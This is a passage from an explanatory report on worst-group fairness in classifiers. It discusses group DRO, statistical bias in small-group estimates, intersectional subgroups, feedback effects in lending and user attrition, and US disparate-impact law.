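| Neural classification tree | nowhere | 88.0% / 92.8% | 86.1% / 88.4% |

Group DRO raised the worst-off group's accuracy by 27 points on Waterbirds and 49 on CelebA. This doesn't contradict Singh and colleagues' theorem. Sagawa and colleagues found that an ordinary network can label almost every CelebA training image correctly, even in the worst-off group. Such a network is already minimax on the training data, and the shortcut causes errors on new images.

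Group DRO needs someone to label the groups in advance, which is expensive and assumes that the developer knows which feature will mislead the model. ExMap and the neural classification tree try to discover the groups. ExMap sorts images by which parts of them influenced an ordinary model's predictions. Garg and colleagues' tree uses the model's mistakes:

1. Train a network to predict the class, such as waterbird or landbird.
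2. Split the training images of each class into an "easy" branch, which the network got right, and a "hard" branch, which it got wrong.
3. Train the network to predict both the class and the branch.
4. Repeat the split if a deeper tree seems to help, and read the final answer from the branch with the highest score.

The mistakes are useful because a network that relies on a shortcut is usually wrong about the minority. Suppose it follows the background in 98% of Waterbirds images. It then misclassifies 98% of the 5% of birds on the "wrong" background, or 4.9% of all images. It also misclassifies 2% of the other 95%, or 1.9% of all images. Birds on the wrong background make up about 72% of its mistakes. In the experiments, the hard branches caught 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men.

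The method uses the network's mistakes to find a minority group, so it will miss a group that is easy to learn. Special training also doesn't always help when the data contain a misleading feature. In a set of skin images, coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. But on images without patches, the AUC was 0.922 with ordinary training, 0.923 with group DRO and 0.924 with the tree.

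### Judging by the worst group without training for it

The evidence against special training doesn't count against judging models by their worst-off group. Singh and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which ordinary training meets the minimax standard, so it gives no reason to replace that standard. If ordinary training already gives each group its lowest achievable error, the model meets the minimax standard, though it may still score poorly on a measure of the gap between groups.

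A developer also can't tell whether ordinary training has worked without looking at the worst-off group. The CelebA model gets most blond men wrong despite an average accuracy of 95.7%. Relying on a related score isn't safe either. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy in the worst-off group was significantly lower when they chose group DRO models by their loss on the hardest individual cases than when they chose them by overall accuracy.

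### What else can help the worst-off group

If a group already has its lowest achievable loss, changing the weights can't help it. Pfohl and colleagues concluded that hospitals may need to collect more records from the group or find features that make its outcomes easier to predict. They tested neither remedy, but the reasoning is sound, because more records reduce the errors caused by a small sample and better features can lower the irreducible error.

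Better use of existing data can also help. Deep feature reweighting trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only its last layer on a smaller set with equal numbers from each group. In Garg and colleagues' table, it does better than group DRO for the worst-off group on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA. When Pfohl and colleagues drew equal numbers of patients from each group, the predicted risks of death for Black patients became more accurate, with the average calibration error falling from about 0.65 to 0.3 percentage points. But this balancing generally didn't improve the other results. In the 2026 image benchmark described earlier, making random changes to the training images, which doesn't require group labels, helped the worse-off group on all seven datasets.

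Diana and colleagues note that training a separate model for each group also achieves minimax error if each model is the best for its group. In Pfohl and colleagues' experiments, separate models gave more reliable predicted risks of death for patients under 45 but were generally no better than one shared model. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* points to a likely reason: a shared model can use what it learns from large groups to make up for a small group's lack of data.

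A developer can also train many models in the ordinary way and choose the one that does best for its worst-off group. In *MEDFAIR*, the rule for choosing among trained models had a significant effect on fairness, while the special training methods did not. One of its rules keeps only Pareto-optimal models and picks the one with the highest worst-group AUC. The rule may matter less on tabular data, where Gardner and colleagues found that models with high overall accuracy usually had high worst-group accuracy too (a typical correlation of 0.87).

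Choosing this way normally requires group labels, but Garg and colleagues found a substitute. They stop deepening their tree when its lowest accuracy among the groups formed by its own easy and hard branches falls too far. On their benchmarks, this lowest accuracy closely tracked accuracy in the true worst-off group.

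## How reliably can the worst-off group's performance be measured?

Developers can only estimate a model's worst-group score from a sample of people, and the estimate for a small group can be off by many points. The lowest of several groups' estimates is also too low on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 20 groups with 100 sick patients in each, and the model's true TPR is 90% in every group. By chance, it might catch 93 patients in one group and 86 in another. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is

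√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points.

Each group has a 7% chance of a measured TPR of 85% or lower, so the chance that at least one of the 20 groups measures that low is 78%. On average, the lowest of the 20 estimates is about 84% and the highest about 95%. The hospital would therefore report a worst-group TPR about 6 points below the true value, and a gap of about 11 points between the best and worst groups when the true gap is zero.

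This bias doesn't depend on the groups being equal, because the lowest estimate is never higher than the estimate for the truly worst-off group, which is right on average. For the same reason, the highest estimate tends to be too high. A gap measure includes both errors, and in this example its bias is twice that of the worst-group measure.

The bias grows if the hospital divides the same 2,000 sick patients into more groups. The true TPR is 90% throughout this table.

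| Groups | Sick patients in each | Standard error | Average lowest TPR | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 89.5% | 1 point |
| 5 | 400 | 1.5 points | 88% | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 100 | 3 points | 84% | 11 points |
| 50 | 40 | 4.7 points | 78% | 21 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. All six disparity measures they tested overstated the true differences. They warn that a company could wrongly conclude that its model is less equal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands, just because there are more languages. The company might then try to correct a gap that doesn't exist and make the model worse for everyone.

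The bias of the minimum nearly disappears when one group is clearly the worst off. If one of the 20 groups had a true TPR of 70%, it would almost always have the lowest estimate, which would average about 70%. But the highest estimate would still be about 95%, so the measured gap would be about 25 points instead of the true 20. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies experiments that pick the best of several options, likewise finds that the bias is largest when samples are small and options are nearly tied. Some corrections are too large in those cases, and when there is a clear winner, the uncorrected estimate is often the most accurate.

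Choosing between models creates an error in the other direction. If a developer tests 50 models and keeps the one with the highest worst-group score, that score is probably too high because it is partly due to chance. The developer can't count on the two errors cancelling, so the chosen model needs to be tested again on new people.

### Confidence intervals and many comparisons

A confidence interval shows how uncertain each group's estimate is. If the model catches 84 of 100 sick patients in a group, the usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 77% to 91%. A true TPR of 90% is therefore still plausible for that group.

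The usual standard error formula fails for very small groups. If a group has five sick patients and the model detects all of them, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a model with a true TPR of 55% would detect all five about one time in 20. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for testing models on small groups, therefore uses a different method to calculate intervals for the AUC of groups with 50 or fewer samples.

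Even if each 95% interval is accurate on its own, the chance that at least one misses its group's true rate grows with the number of groups, reaching 64% with 20 separate groups. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% chance of error equally among the groups, allowing 0.25% for each. For a TPR of 90% and 100 sick patients, this widens the interval from ±5.9 points to ±9.1. The hospital would need about 2.4 times as many sick patients in every group to restore the original width.

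Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer less wasteful corrections that account for overlaps between groups. To certify that a model performs well enough, they use the stricter guarantee that all the certificates are probably right at once. Some mistakes are tolerable when flagging possible problems, so there they limit the expected share of false flags, for example to 10%. But small samples still leave much undecided. In one simulation, their method certified only 15% of the groups that met the standard when it had data on 100 people, and 71% when it had data on 1,600.

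### Borrowing information from other groups

Shrinkage makes small groups' estimates less erratic by pulling them towards the average:

shrunk estimate = average + w × (group's estimate − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the group's estimate and τ is the typical difference between groups' true rates. Suppose the average TPR is 90% and τ is 4 points. A group of 25 sick patients has a standard error of about 6 points, so w is 0.31, and a measured TPR of 76% becomes 86%. With 400 sick patients, w is 0.88 and the same 76% becomes 78%.

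In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested two classical kinds of shrinkage and a method of their own on hospital records of diabetes patients. Their method estimates performance for a group such as older Hispanic women partly from results for other older people, other Hispanic people and other women. All three methods were substantially more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The new method also gave reliable confidence intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones.

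Shrinkage can hide a small group that the model serves badly, which is a drawback for minimax fairness. If the true TPR of the group of 25 is 76%, the shrunk estimate will average about 86%, and the group will appear to meet a floor of 80%. Shrinkage reduces the average error across all groups, but a hospital looking for the worst-off group cares most about the estimate for a group that differs from the rest.

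Lum and colleagues instead correct the measure of disparity. They use the variance between groups because its bias has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the 20-group example, the true variance is zero, but the measured variance averages 0.0009, as if the groups' TPRs typically differed from their average by 3 points. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance removes this bias.

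A confidence interval for the result needs a further correction. Such intervals are often computed by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data and so adds chance variation a second time. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally well-served groups of 50 people, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance, even after the first correction. When they corrected for both sources of variation, 99.7% of the intervals did. On the Adult census data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected ones included zero.

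This method helps an institution that uses a gap measure. It doesn't identify the worst-off group or estimate that group's TPR, so it can't show whether a model meets a floor. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the groups are equal. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in false-negative rates between their groups, and concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the rates differed.

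### How small is too small?

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate when a group is too small to show a statistically significant disadvantage. They compare the share of each group that gets the unfavourable decision, using one method for large groups and another for small ones. If a bank refuses 30% of all applicants, at least 6 people in a group of 10 must be refused for the difference to be significant. If it refuses half, at least 9 must be. If it refuses 90%, even refusing everyone in a group is significant only when the group has at least 35 members.

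Many institutions leave groups below a minimum size out of their reports or merge them into "other". This removes the noisiest estimates, but a group that is left out can't appear as the worst-off group in the report. Merging is little better, because a good result for one small group can offset a bad result for another.

Giving small groups less weight has a similar effect. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, criticise a rule proposed by Kearns and colleagues that multiplies each group's gap from the average by its share of the population. If the limit on this weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a gap of 100 points passes. The rule can also discourage data collection. Suppose accuracy is 85% on average and 15% in one group. The weighted gap is 0.007 if that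 group is 1% of the data and 0.14 if it is 20%, so collecting more of its records makes the same model look less fair.

Himmelreich and colleagues treat fairness across small groups as a problem of statistical uncertainty, and propose testing every group against the same floor. Their "optimist" passes a model unless the data show that some group is below the floor, while their "pessimist" passes it only if the data show that every group is above it. The table applies both tests to one group, using an 80% floor and their 90% intervals.

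| Sick patients | Caught | Interval for the TPR | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 35% to 85% | pass | fail |
| 100 | 60 | 52% to 68% | fail | fail |
| 10 | 9 | 74% to 100% | pass | fail |
| 100 | 90 | 85% to 95% | pass | pass |

The optimist's test could give a hospital a reason to collect little data on a group it serves badly. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this problem in 18 datasets and found that scores on both tests tended to rise with more data, partly because the models improved. The pessimist's test removes that reason but is hard to pass. An exact calculation shows that even if the model catches every sick patient in a group, there must be at least 14 of them to establish a TPR above 80% at the usual 5% level. In an example from Himmelreich and colleagues, combining a few attributes, including gender, ethnicity and nationality, produces 2,592 groups.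 Testing them all would take at least 36,000 sick patients.

For a high-risk use such as diagnosis, the pessimist's test seems the better default, since patients are the ones harmed when a model wrongly passes. But if a model fails because of missing data, the hospital should collect more data, since the failure is not evidence that the model serves the group badly.

### From the training data to new people

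So far, the hospital has tested a finished model on people who played no part in its training. Errors on the training data are a less reliable guide, especially for small groups. Diana and colleagues prove a limit on how far a group's training error can be from its error on new people. With probability at least 1 − δ,

difference ≤ C × √( (ln(1/δ) + d × ln n) / n )

where n is the number of people from the group in the training data, d measures how flexible the class of models is, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For the highest error among K groups, δ is divided by K and the limit is the largest one for any group, which is usually that of the smallest group. When the term with d dominates, the limit is about seven times as large for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000. Adding people from the larger groups doesn't reduce it.

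Minimax training can make this problem worse. If it gives equal total weight to a group of 100 and a group of 10,000, each person in the smaller group counts 100 times as much. The model may then fit the peculiarities of those 100 people, which Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *To Pool or Not To Pool*, call "overfitting to fairness".

However, Cousins and colleagues also show that training one model for all groups gives small groups some protection. Training is unlikely to select a model that does badly on the larger groups, which effectively narrows the set of models that could overfit the small group's data. They measured how well the available models could fit random noise, which indicates how much they could overfit. In an example with groups of 6,500, 3,000 and 500 people and training that minimised a weighted average of their errors, counting only the models that training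 was likely to select lowered this measure from 0.183 to 0.135 for the smallest group but barely changed it for the largest.

In a second simulation, the groups made up 75%, 20% and 5% of the data. Shared models almost always did better on new people from the two smaller groups than models trained on each group separately. Separate models did better than shared ones for the smallest group only when that group had about 1,600 people. Cousins and colleagues made the groups similar, so a shared model may help less when the same features predict different outcomes in different groups.

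Accurate labels don't solve the problem of small samples. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, tries to derive a general limit on fairness from this kind of difficulty. The theorem covers tasks with perfectly clean labels, where some classifier would make no errors. It concerns the ratio of the error rate outside a group to the error rate inside it, with the inside rate raised to a set minimum if it falls below that. For any training method and sample size, there are tasks on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4, or arbitrarily close to it.

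Equal error rates above the set minimum would give a ratio of 1, which satisfies the bound, so the theorem does not support Than's interpretation that disparity is unavoidable. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of near-zero error for everyone outside the group on every possible task. It is also a worst-case result, so a hospital can't use it to predict how large the differences will be on its own data.

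### Finer groups reveal more and measure worse

A model can perform equally well across races and across sexes but perform poorly for some combinations of race and sex. Suppose each of the four combinations below has 100 sick patients.

| TPR | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Race B | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Both races | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Grouping people by race alone or by sex alone gives a lowest true positive rate of 85% and no gap between groups, but grouping them by both gives a lowest rate of 75% and a gap of 20 points.

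Dividing a group cannot raise the true lowest TPR, because a group's TPR is an average over its parts. But the lowest estimate would tend to fall even if all the parts had the same true TPR, as in the earlier table. A fall therefore doesn't prove that the hospital has found a badly served group. With 100 sick patients in each combination, a difference of 20 points is about four times its standard error and very unlikely to be chance, but with 10 in each it is only 1.3 times its standard error.

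Groups shrink quickly when they are defined by several attributes at once. Herlihy and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. It included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of age, sex and race had fewer than 25 patients. A group's true positive rate (TPR) is calculated from even fewer patients, because it uses only those whose true label is positive.

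Groups that combine several attributes can still be informative when there is enough data. Cherian and Candès checked the COMPAS scores of 6,781 defendants for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate at least 5 points above the average. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, the high false positive rates were concentrated in the young, which a comparison by race alone would not show.

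A hospital can therefore report results for broad groups, which have narrow intervals, alongside results for combinations of groups, which have wider ones. It should choose the combinations before seeing the results if possible, because each extra group it tests adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Hospitals often can't calculate how well a model performs for a group, because their records don't show who belongs to it. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 1% with information on socioeconomic factors.

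Bissoto and colleagues searched a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays for groups of similar images instead of relying on records. They had trained a model to detect an enlarged heart, and they used its predictions and internal features, along with features from a general-purpose image model, to sort the test images into 15 clusters.

| Measure | Range across recorded groups | Range across discovered groups |
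|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| TPR | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices explained the clusters better than race or sex did. Pacemakers were a defining feature of one cluster with low accuracy. The records didn't explain other differences, such as why one cluster with support devices, such as tubes, had a true positive rate of 39% and another had a rate of 15%.

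Some of the wider range comes from the search itself. Because the search used the model's predictions, it could group images that the model classifies as positive into one cluster, which would almost automatically have a high TPR and a high FPR. The cluster with 61% accuracy fits this pattern, with a TPR and an FPR of 98%. The lowest TPR, 10%, has a margin of error of 10 points. Disease prevalence also varies between clusters, from 8% to 61%, which affects accuracy. The clusters are useful leads for doctors to investigate, but the ranges don't show how much worse the model performs for any recognisable group of patients.

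A search with no restrictions would be useless, because it could pick out just the sick patients whom the model missed, a group with a TPR of zero. Even a restricted search favours groups that look bad by chance. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) describes the same problem in searches for groups of patients with an unusual outcome. Picking a group because its effect is large exaggerates the effect, but the search may also include some of the wrong people, which dilutes it. The two errors can cancel, so an uncorrected estimate looks accurate by accident.

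Cherian and Candès recommend using one part of the data to find a short list of groups that people can describe, such as "women over 70 with a pacemaker", and testing those groups on the rest. The rest played no role in choosing the groups, so it doesn't exaggerate their errors. But if the hospital splits its data in half, the standard errors in the test are about 40% larger than with all the data, and a group too small to appear in both halves can't be both found and tested.

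## What happens to the groups after the classifier is in use?

Even a perfect measurement of the worst-off group describes people as they were before the classifier made decisions about them. A loan can raise or lower a borrower's credit score, and people who get poor service may stop using a product. A classifier that looks fairer on past data can therefore leave a group worse off later.

### When more loans harm the people who get them

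Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a lender with two groups of applicants. Each applicant has a credit score, and a higher score means a better chance of repaying. In their simulations, the score rises by 75 points if the borrower repays and falls by 150 if the borrower defaults. A refusal leaves it unchanged. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

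75p − 150(1 − p)

This is zero when p is two-thirds, so lending to people with a lower chance of repaying reduces their scores on average.

If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender's break-even point is an 80% chance of repayment. Liu and colleagues assume that the lender's break-even point is higher than the borrowers', because a default loses the money lent while a repayment earns only the interest. Under that assumption, they prove that a lender who simply maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. But the lender turns away people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, who would gain from a loan on average. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, call these people "investment candidates". They call the opposite case, where the lender profits from loans that lower borrowers' scores,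 "extractive".

Suppose a group has 100 applicants. Thirty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default.

| Who gets a loan | Approval rate | TPR | Average change in score | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 90% applicants | 30% | 44% | +15.8 points | 15 |
| The 90% and 75% applicants | 50% | 68% | +19.5 points | 10 |
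| Everyone | 100% | 100% | −10.5 points | −90 |

Lending more to a disadvantaged group helps it up to a point, then harms it. Demographic parity can push a lender past that point because it requires equal approval rates even when the group has lower scores. Equal opportunity can do the same, but if the disadvantaged group already has the higher true positive rate, the lender may instead close the gap by giving it fewer loans.

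Liu and colleagues tested both measures on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When the ratio was ten to one, the lender was stricter with everybody, and demographic parity did not lower that average. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case. They also show that if a lender underestimates a group's scores, these measures cause harm in fewer situations, because the lender starts out approving too few of the group's members.

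A worst-group standard doesn't remove the danger. In the table, the approval rate and the TPR are both highest when everyone gets a loan, which is the worst result for the group's scores. To guard against this, a lender has to measure what happens to borrowers afterwards. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could maximise the disadvantaged group's average change in score while limiting how much profit it gives up. In the example, a lender willing to give up 5 units of profit would approve only the first 50 applicants.

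### Comparing the two standards after the scores change

Valdrighi and colleagues used the same kind of lending model to compare a worst-group measure with a gap measure. They calculated a refusal rate for each group in two versions. One counts every member the lender refuses, and the other counts only refused members who would have repaid. As before, the worst-group measure is the higher rate, and the gap measure is the difference between the rates.

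The lender then chooses a cut-off score for each group to minimise

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

where unfairness is one of those two measures and λ, the fairness weight, runs from 0 to 1. At zero, the lender considers only its own loss.

Under the worst-group measure, raising λ never lowers either group's approval rate. Refusing more people from the better-off group would cost the lender money without reducing the higher of the two costs, so the lender has no reason to do it. Under the gap measure, those refusals count as an improvement, and refusing borderline applicants costs the lender little. Raising λ under this measure can therefore lower the better-off group's approval rate, though never the disadvantaged group's. The same levelling down appears on fixed data.

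On past data, a higher λ can never reduce the lender's loss. Valdrighi and colleagues studied whether it can once people's scores have changed. The main condition of their theorem for the worst-group measure is that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point must leave that person, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than if it had refused them. If this holds, then for every λ below some positive level, there is a higher λ that does at least as well on both the lender's loss and fairness, and better on at least one of them. If only wrongful refusals count as a loss to the group, the theorem also requires that refusals lower scores no more than defaults do.

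For example, suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on average when an applicant has an 83% chance of repaying. If such an applicant repays, their score rises, and their chance of repaying a second loan might be 90%, which would earn the lender 0.4 units on average. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Accepting applicants slightly below the break-even point therefore loses the lender very little now and earns it more later, on average.

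The gap standard needs two more conditions. The lender must gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses by refusing good customers in the other group. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the other group after the scores change, because the gap could then widen in the opposite direction.

### Results on credit scores

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants from the same American credit data, 88% of them white and 12% Black. Both standards lowered the cut-off for Black applicants. The cut-off for white applicants stayed near 600 under the worst-group standard but rose to 700 under the gap standard when λ was close to 0.4. A modest λ reduced the lender's later loss under the worst-group standard. Under the gap standard, that loss was lowest at λ = 0, because the lender lost more by refusing white applicants than it gained by accepting more Black applicants.

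They then varied how much a repayment raises a score, using the worst-group standard and keeping the penalty for default at 150 points. The last two columns show the smallest λ that the theorem's argument does not rule out, and the cut-off for Black applicants at that λ. With λ at zero, the cut-off was about 655.

| Rise after repayment | Smallest λ worth considering | Cut-off for Black applicants |
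|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 points | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 points | 0.27 | 550 |

The more a repaid loan helps borrowers, the more weight the lender should give to fairness, even if it considers only its own interests. The values of λ have no meaning outside this experiment, since they depend on how the researchers scaled the lender's loss and the unfairness measure.

A later gain for the lender doesn't mean that borrowers are better off. Valdrighi and colleagues showed this by simulating an extreme case in which repayment never raises a score and default lowers it by 150 points. As λ rose, accuracy, which they used to measure the lender's loss, improved while Black applicants became less likely to repay.

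Suppose an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying. If the lender refuses them twice, the second refusal has a 45% chance of being an error. If the lender instead approves the first loan and they default, their chance of repaying might fall to 10%, and a refusal the second time would then have only a 10% chance of being an error. The lender's predictions have improved because its loan damaged the applicant's credit. The gain disappeared when the researchers counted only the profits and losses on loans that were made. A lender that judges its model by accuracy would therefore need to track borrowers' credit scores as well.

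### What the comparison assumes

The theorem covers two groups, with one score per person and a separate cut-off for each group. The law may forbid separate cut-offs in lending. If both groups had to share a cut-off, the lender could not accept more Black applicants without also accepting more white applicants with the same scores. The model also assumes that the link between score and repayment stays fixed, so it does not account for a recession or a change in the job market.

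The scores change only once. The comparison covers the lender's loss after that change but not the cost of the first round of extra loans. Leaving out that cost hardly matters for a cut-off just below break-even, but it could matter when the cut-off falls from 655 to 550.

Fairness may cost less over many rounds than in a single round. Jabbari and Wang require the difference between two groups' average scores to stay below a limit. They prove that in a single round, a strict limit can cost a lender almost all its profit, even if the groups start out nearly identical. Over many rounds, simple policies that invest in raising scores can meet the limit at a low cost.

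Many rounds can also change how the two standards compare. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a lending simulator with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting differences are based on the Adult census data. People apply more often when their group is richer or has recently received loans. The lender is an algorithm that learns from experience and accounts for how its decisions affect who applies. It is optimized for profit along with one of the aims below.

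| Aim besides profit | Final wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap in wealth | 46.5 | 1.05 |
| Highest wealth for the poorer group | 3,082 | 0.10 |
| Smallest gap in TPR | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Highest TPR for the worse-off group | 208 | 1.23 |
| None | 1,181 | 4.67 |

When the aim concerned wealth, the gap standard did far better by these measures. Under the worst-group standard, women gained ten times as much as men, so the algorithm seems to have overshot instead of prioritizing men once they were poorer. When the aim concerned the TPR, the worst-group standard left a smaller wealth gap, but its results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 1,329) that the advantage is uncertain.

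Palit and colleagues conclude that lenders should penalise the gap in wealth. But they compare the two standards mainly by a gap, and neither the gap nor the ratio shows how wealthy the poorer group became. In the simulator, a default also doesn't make anyone poorer, so the harm from excessive lending that Liu and colleagues describe can't occur.

The more robust lesson is that the TPR leaves out people who stop applying, because it counts only applicants. With either TPR aim, women gradually stopped applying. Under the gap version, the lender treated creditworthy applicants almost equally, but the share of women receiving a loan in each period peaked at roughly 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men kept rising.

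### When badly served users leave

People can also disappear from the data that developers use to retrain a model. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services such as speech recognition, where users who get poor results may leave. In their model, each group changes from one round to the next as follows:

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

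Suppose the share of each group's users who leave each round equals the group's error rate, and each round brings 700 new users from group A and 300 from group B. A group's size stops changing when as many users leave as arrive, so its final size is the number of new users per round divided by its error rate.

| Error, group A | Error, group B | Users in A | Users in B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
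| 10% | 15% | 7,000 | 2,000 | 22% |
| 10% | 30% | 7,000 | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 2,333 | 1,000 | 30% |

If group B's error doubles, the group shrinks by half. Ordinary training then gives B less weight, and B's error may rise again. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this loop can start even when two groups have equal sizes and equal errors. If improving the model for one group worsens it enough for the other, a small random difference in group size can grow until the model mostly serves one group. In their simulation of such a case, ordinary training began with high accuracy for both groups, but on most runs one group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds.

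The last row of the table shows that equal errors can also stop B's share from shrinking. But if the developer equalises the errors by levelling down, B has no more users than before and A loses two-thirds of its users.

Hashimoto and colleagues instead limit the worst group's loss without needing to know who belongs to which group. The developer chooses the smallest group share to protect, such as 20% of users. Training then minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting of the data could produce within a set distance of the original weights. That distance is large enough to allow all the weight to go on any group with at least the chosen share, so no such group's average loss can exceed the highest average. In practice, the method counts any loss below a certain level as zero and penalises the square of the excess above it.

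If the limit is low enough, enough members of each group stay to keep its share above the chosen minimum. The same guarantee then applies in the next round, so the loop never starts. In the example, keeping B above 20% of users requires an error limit of 15%, if B starts above 20% and no group keeps more than 90% of its users per round. The argument assumes that people leave because of their group's average loss, that new members arrive at a steady rate, and that some model can meet the limit. The last assumption may be false if B's irreducible error is 25%. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in practice, but in their simulation the method kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%.

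They also tested the method on text autocomplete, using tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets with the help of different models, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate what would happen over time. For African-American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with only a slight decline for Standard-American English. The study recorded whether workers said they would stay, not whether they did. The researchers also assigned the tweets at random, so the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed.

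A method that protects every possible group of a given size focuses on the people with the highest losses, who may not form a recognisable group. Some of them may have wrong labels or have supplied misleading data on purpose. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the groups that need protection are already known and may not be the ones it protects.

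## Do laws and public tests ask for small gaps or for a floor?

American and European discrimination law mostly compares groups with each other. Some newer rules make developers report how well a system works for each group, but they rarely set a minimum that every group must get. A company can therefore sometimes pass a legal test by treating the better-served group worse, although other parts of the law may forbid this.

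### Disparate impact and the four-fifths ratio

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 1971, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban covers neutral practices that fall more harshly on one group, even if the employer meant no harm. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes the three steps of a case:

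1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the first step, federal agencies have long used the four-fifths ratio from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. This ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of disparate impact, though they can also act on smaller differences or disregard larger ones that are based on few people.

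Suppose a hiring tool passes 120 of 200 applicants from group A (60%) and 42 of 100 from group B (42%). The ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, which falls short of 0.80. The employer could reach 0.80 by passing six more people from B or by rejecting 15 more from A. The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer counts. If a tool passed 99% of A and 96% of B, the ratio of pass rates would be 0.97, although the tool would reject B's applicants four times as often as A's (4% versus 1%).

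The third step considers performance again. Suppose 100 of A's applicants and 50 of B's are qualified, and every version of the tool passes 30 unqualified applicants from A and 7 from B.

| Version | Qualified people passed, A | Qualified people passed, B | Total | Four-fifths ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 90 | 35 | 125 | 0.70 |
| Levelled down | 70 | 35 | 105 | 0.84 |
| Shifts places from A to B | 83 | 42 | 125 | 0.87 |
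| Better for B only | 90 | 42 | 132 | 0.82 |

The levelled-down version scores higher on the ratio than the version that is better for B and no worse for A. But a worker could not offer the levelled-down version as an equally effective alternative, because it finds 20 fewer qualified people. The last two versions would both qualify as equally effective alternatives. The third step therefore protects the employer's overall results but doesn't guarantee any group a minimum.

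Other rules also limit levelling down. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The Court held that discarding the results was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests, so an employer who raised the cut-off for group A alone could satisfy the ratio and still break the law.

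### What changed in 2025 and 2026

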